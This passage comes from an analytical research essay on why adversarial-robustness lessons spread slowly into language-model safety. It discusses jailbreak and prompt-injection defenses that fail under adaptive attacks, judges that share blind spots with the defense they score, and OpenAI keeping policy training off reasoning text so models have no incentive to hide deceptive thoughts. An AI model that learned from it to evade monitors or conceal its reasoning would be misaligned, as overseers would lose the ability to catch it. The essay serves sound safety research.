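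None of this carries over well to text. There is no formal definition of a harmful answer, and no natural limit on what an attacker may type. Text consists of separate words, so a gradient is a much poorer guide to which change to make, and people often find better attacks than programs do. Nasr and colleagues organized a contest with more than 500 participants, who together succeeded on all of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded on 69%. Researchers with a new defense can't easily hold a contest of that size before submitting a paper.

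Scoring is also harder because researchers often use a language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the defense contains the same judge and blocks every answer the judge labels harmful. This defense would get a perfect score even if it let harmful answers through, because the test would miss the same ones. A developer who trains against a monitor and then evaluates the model with that monitor has the same problem.

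Rando and colleagues also present two opposing views. One is that the field may only look stuck because it has moved from toy problems to real ones. The other is that preventing jailbreaks may be simpler than classifying pictures, since a model should never give out certain information, whereas "guacamole" is the right label for some pictures. They reply to the second view that people can express the same dangerous information in many ways, or ask for it in harmless-looking pieces. They recommend that researchers who want scientific progress work on small, well-defined problems where they can measure it.

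If they are right, researchers can know the lesson and want to apply it but lack the resources to run a good test. Their published results look much the same as those of researchers who know the lesson and ignore it.

Practice in 2026 has been mixed, which fits this explanation. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reported in April that most evaluations still used a fixed attack strategy. A month later, *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) said that adaptive evaluation "has become a prerequisite for credible LLM-safety claims", and credited the method to Tramèr and colleagues. Both could be true if researchers accept a standard before they can meet it.

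Two papers from that summer show how researchers' budgets limit testing against adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tests a new defense with six adaptive attacks, but on only 40 cases, compared with 420 for the fixed attacks. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) uses an attacker who knows the defense for every result except those for one defense, which the researchers openly say they couldn't afford to test that way.

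A defense can look better after more rigorous testing. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) re-tested a defense that controls an AI agent's actions and found that adaptive attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% before. The result is preliminary (n = 3).

### OpenAI's decision in 2024

In at least one case, people applied the lesson in a new setting before anyone had published an experiment there. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on September 12, 2024, about six months before it published its results on penalizing reasoning text. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), explains that OpenAI might one day want to monitor the reasoning for signs that the model was manipulating its user. This would work only if the model was free to express its thoughts unaltered, so OpenAI ruled out training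 the chain of thought to comply with company policies or suit users' preferences.

The company also decided not to show users the raw reasoning, and its announcement cited user experience, competitive advantage and monitoring as reasons. Two years later, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI had hidden the reasoning to protect it from pressure to supervise it, and that stopping other companies from training their models on it had been a secondary reason. He had reason to favor this ranking, but the announcement shows that monitoring was one of the reasons from the start.

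Another passage in the announcement seems at odds with the decision. It says that building OpenAI's policies into the chain of thought was an effective way to teach the model values. Perhaps the company taught the model to reason about its rules without grading whether the reasoning complied with them, but the announcement doesn't explain. In a forum thread titled *OpenAI o1*, one reader found the two passages contradictory. Another called the decision a favorite detail because the model would have no incentive to hide deceptive thoughts, so at least one outsider understood the point immediately, without an experiment.

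This doesn't prove that the lesson came from another subfield. The announcement mentions neither Goodhart's law nor adversarial examples, and someone could have worked out the danger independently. But people at OpenAI had relevant experience, since Gao and colleagues had measured overoptimization there in 2022. The company may also have had unpublished results.

It's hard to say how much OpenAI's rule achieved. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) used 13 evaluations and found most leading reasoning models fairly monitorable. During two of OpenAI's own large training runs, monitorability rose at first and then changed little. But the evaluations included some models from other companies, so the results may not be due to OpenAI's rule. A proper test would compare a model trained under the rule with a copy trained with policy penalties on its reasoning.

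### Researchers who changed subfields

Some alignment researchers had already borrowed the idea of robustness. Hendrycks and colleagues had recommended monitoring as a way to catch models that game their objectives. Nine months later, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) added that the monitoring systems themselves "need to be robust to adversaries." It also said that if a proxy becomes hard enough to game, the easiest way to score well on it may be to do what people wanted.

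Researchers brought other ideas with them. Aleksander Mądry was at MIT when he co-wrote the 2020 re-test, and Korbak and colleagues list him at OpenAI in 2025. In the talk *Are aligned language models adversarially aligned?*, Carlini (2023) asked whether researchers could use adversarial techniques to test alignment.

In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic to continue this work. He wanted to be somewhere that trained large models so that he could influence their design before release. He also complained that getting papers approved at DeepMind had become much harder. This is only his side of a dispute, and he kept the details private. If he is right, a company's publication rules can also keep a lesson from spreading, even when its researchers know the lesson and want to share it.

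By October 2025 he was working with people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich to re-test the 12 defenses. This is fairly good evidence that people carry testing habits with them. But the habits spread slowly, and two years after his talk most inventors were still using fixed attacks.

### Seven cases against six explanations

The table below compares seven cases with the six explanations. Each of the first four explanations names an obstacle to carrying the lesson over. It "predicts" a case if the lesson didn't carry over while the obstacle was present, or carried over once people removed it. It "fails" if things went wrong without the obstacle or went right despite it. "Known but not acted on" predicts a case if people knew the lesson and ignored it, and fails if they didn't know it or tried to follow it. "Less general" predicts a case if training against a detector turned out well,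 and fails if the old problem returned in the new setting. "Silent" means that the evidence doesn't show whether the explanation fits.

| Case | Separate vocabularies | Separate communities | Rewards for novelty | Shared structure hard to see | Known but not acted on | Less general than its slogan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-learning researchers overlook earlier work on spam and malware | Predicts | Predicts | Silent | Predicts | Fails | Fails |
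| 13 image defenses fall to better adaptive attacks (2020) | Fails | Fails | Silent | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 12 language-model defenses fall to adaptive attacks (2025) | Fails for two, silent for ten | Fails for two, silent for ten | Silent | Fails for two, silent for ten | Silent | Fails |
| OpenAI keeps policy training off reasoning text (2024) | Silent | Silent | Silent | Fails | Fails | Silent |
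| Testing habits follow researchers into language-model safety | Silent | Predicts | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| OpenAI's graders read reasoning text despite a rule | Fails | Fails | Silent | Fails | Fails | Silent |
| Goodfire uses probes as rewards and they keep working | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Predicts |

"Fails" means only that an explanation can't account for that case. The separation between research communities may well have delayed deep-learning researchers by years, even though it had nothing to do with the failure of the 13 image defenses.

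The 2025 re-test should be marked "known but not acted on" only if the inventors could have run a stronger test and chose a fixed list because it was easier. Nasr and colleagues describe the tests that the inventors ran but not any they considered and gave up on, so we can't tell from their account whether this was the case.

None of the six explanations predicts the 2020 re-test or the grading accident at OpenAI. In both cases, people had adopted a procedure to deal with the problem but had no reliable way to check that they were following it properly. Outside testers later provided a check for the defenses, and OpenAI built its own, the scan that Redwood Research reviewed.

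Poor execution is therefore a plausible seventh explanation. But the idea came from these two cases, so they can't also count as evidence for it. Testing it would take new cases, such as companies that adopted the same rule with and without an automatic check. It also comes close to a broad reading of "known but not acted on", since a company that never checks its rule arguably hasn't acted on the lesson. The difference matters in practice because better tools would help a company that carries out the lesson badly, but a company that ignores it needs a reason to care.

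### How much weight the comparison can bear

Seven cases are very few for telling six possible causes apart. Each cause can be present or absent, which gives 64 combinations, and seven cases can cover at most seven of them. No two of the cases differ in only one respect. In the case of the overlooked security research, three explanations all predict what happened, and nothing in the record favors one over the others.

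The two re-tests come closest to a controlled comparison because Carlini and Tramèr worked on both and applied the same standard. Adaptive testing was nearly universal among image defenses in 2020 but uncommon among language-model defenses in 2025. By then, the setting had changed from images to text, new people had entered the field, and a good test had become much harder to run. Wagner's two defenses help a little in separating these causes, because he had already studied the same problem in images. The difficulty of the test is the most likely of the three causes for those two, but two defenses from overlapping teams can't settle the question for the other ten.

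The choice of cases is another problem. Tramèr and colleagues were more careful than most. They chose defenses that illustrated different ideas and reported every one they initially selected, so they didn't leave out any that survived. But the sample wasn't random, and even if it had been, 13 failures out of 13 would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with about a fifth of all such defenses being sound (0.794¹³ ≈ 0.05).

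The other cases are in the table because somebody thought their outcomes worth publishing. A company that kept a monitor out of training and had no trouble would not appear there if it never said so. Nor would an inventor who tested a defense properly, saw it fail and never wrote it up. Catching a bad defense this way may be common, and the absence of such cases makes researchers look worse at applying the lesson than they are.

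Outcomes can also change after someone has classified them. In 2024, OpenAI's decision was a clear case of applying the lesson in advance. The company later found that graders had read some of the reasoning anyway, and its reasoning text has since become harder to monitor for reasons mostly unrelated to detectors. Someone building the same table in 2028 might put the case in a different row.

A fairer test would fix the predictions before checking the results. Researchers could collect new papers and company plans that propose to use a monitor or probe in training, and record what each team had cited, where its members had worked before, and whether it had held out a separate detector. Only then would they check whether the model evaded the monitor or probe.
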